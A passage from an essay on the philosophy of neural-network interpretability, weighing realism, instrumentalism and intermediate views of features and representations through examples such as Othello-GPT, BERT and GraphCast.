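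The operator can benefit from this without accepting the realist's whole position. She needs to believe that the state helps to cause the behaviour and will keep doing so in the conditions she cares about, but she doesn't need to decide whether the state represents deception, harm or something with no English name. An instrumentalist who won't assume even that the state is a cause has to rely on new inputs being similar to the old ones, and an attacker will try to make them different.

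### Between belief and use

Several philosophers have looked for positions between full realism and instrumentalism. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing all of it, even if the description has exceptions. Feature labels can then be compared by how much they shorten the description.

Suppose we record the value of the unit that tracks the nearest noun's number on 1,000 sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. Listing the value for every sentence takes 1,000 bits. If we already know each sentence's subject, we can say that the unit matches the subject's number and list the 50 exceptions. Picking out one sentence in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so this takes about 500 bits plus a short statement of the rule. If we say that the unit matches the nearest noun, there are no exceptions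 to list. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, but "nearest noun" describes the unit much better.

This makes belief in a feature a matter of degree, which researchers can measure. But patterns in the activations alone don't show what the network uses. The unit that stored the tense of film reviews fits its label perfectly, even though the network doesn't use it. To find out what the network uses, we would have to check whether the label also shortens our description of the outputs and of the effects of edits.

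Frances Egan holds, as Richmond summarises her view, that the scientific theory of a cognitive system is mathematical and non-representational, and that talk of content is a "gloss" that helps us connect the mathematics to what the system can do. For the small network that learned addition on a clock face, the theory would describe the calculations its layers perform, and "this state represents the sum" would be the gloss. Egan's view fits networks well because we already have the complete mathematics. But a list of every multiplication in BERT explains very little. Researchers still need a way to decide which simpler descriptions are accurate, and this is where they start to use words like "noun" and "verb".

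Richmond thinks that describing a system in representational terms lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears, tracked the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers understand one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, by treating it as standing for an irregularity in the moon's motion. They can then use what they know about the moon to work out how the gears behave, without settling whether bronze can represent anything in a philosopher's sense.

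The same account fits Othello-GPT. When researchers treat its states as standing for discs, they can use the rules of the game to predict what the later layers will do after they edit those states. Richmond expects this strategy to work best when a system has been shaped to deal with the domain and has few shortcuts from input to output. Training shaped Othello-GPT to deal with Othello, but late in the game it often finds correct moves before the full board is readable, so the rules should describe its late-game play less completely.

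Richmond also treats error as part of the modelling strategy. Calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that scientists most want to explain. They may set it aside, or study it if it reveals something about the mechanism. On this view, researchers can say that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" if that helps explain its failure, and they can still test the explanation by switching the state to *noun*.

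Richmond does not regard this as instrumentalism. Scientists who explain things this way make true or false claims about causes, and he believes in the things they describe. He only denies that we need to define a special property of representation to understand how such explanations work. This seems right for most interpretability research, since the experiments test causal claims and would come out the same under any definition. It is less satisfying when people disagree about whether a model is lying. They may want to know whether the model really represents its statement as false, and Richmond would tell them to ask whether treating its states that way gives the most accurate account of what it does.

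Bence Nanay has defended entity realism about mental representations, which means believing in the representations without believing any particular theory of them. In a network, this would let a researcher believe in a feature for refusal while being unsure how the model computes it. Richmond's point about trees also applies. Evidence that the feature exists and has effects is good evidence for an entity, but the researcher needs more before calling it a representation.

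### What does the success of a whole network support?

Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false, and his argument might also apply to networks that predict the world well. Rowbottom and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, discuss GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. In tests on weather after its training period, it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. This is hard to explain if nothing inside GraphCast corresponds to anything in the atmosphere.

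Rowbottom and colleagues previously argued that such success supports the existence of representations. They now defend the weaker conclusion that it supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were also about something. They consider the new argument more plausible because it claims less, and they think both anti-realists and realists who believe only in parts of a theory can accept it. The weaker conclusion fits the evidence well, because accurate forecasts suggest a correspondence between the network and the weather but don't show what would make any internal state *about* the weather.

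The argument shares the weakness that Howson found in Putnam's. We can't say how strongly GraphCast's success supports the claim that it has quasi-representations unless we know roughly how often networks succeed without them. Researchers could estimate this only by looking inside many successful networks.

It also matters whether the whole network or a state inside it is supposed to do the representing. Eamon Duede argues that deep learning models represent their targets, but as highly idealised models. A meteorologist might accept that GraphCast as a whole represents the atmosphere, as a conventional computer model does, and still doubt that any single direction inside it represents a cyclone. Two networks with different internal states could make identical forecasts, so an argument from their success would support claims about either network's states equally. To show that one of them has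 a state for a cyclone, researchers would have to find the state, change it to place the cyclone a few hundred kilometres away, and check whether the wind and rain in the forecast move too.
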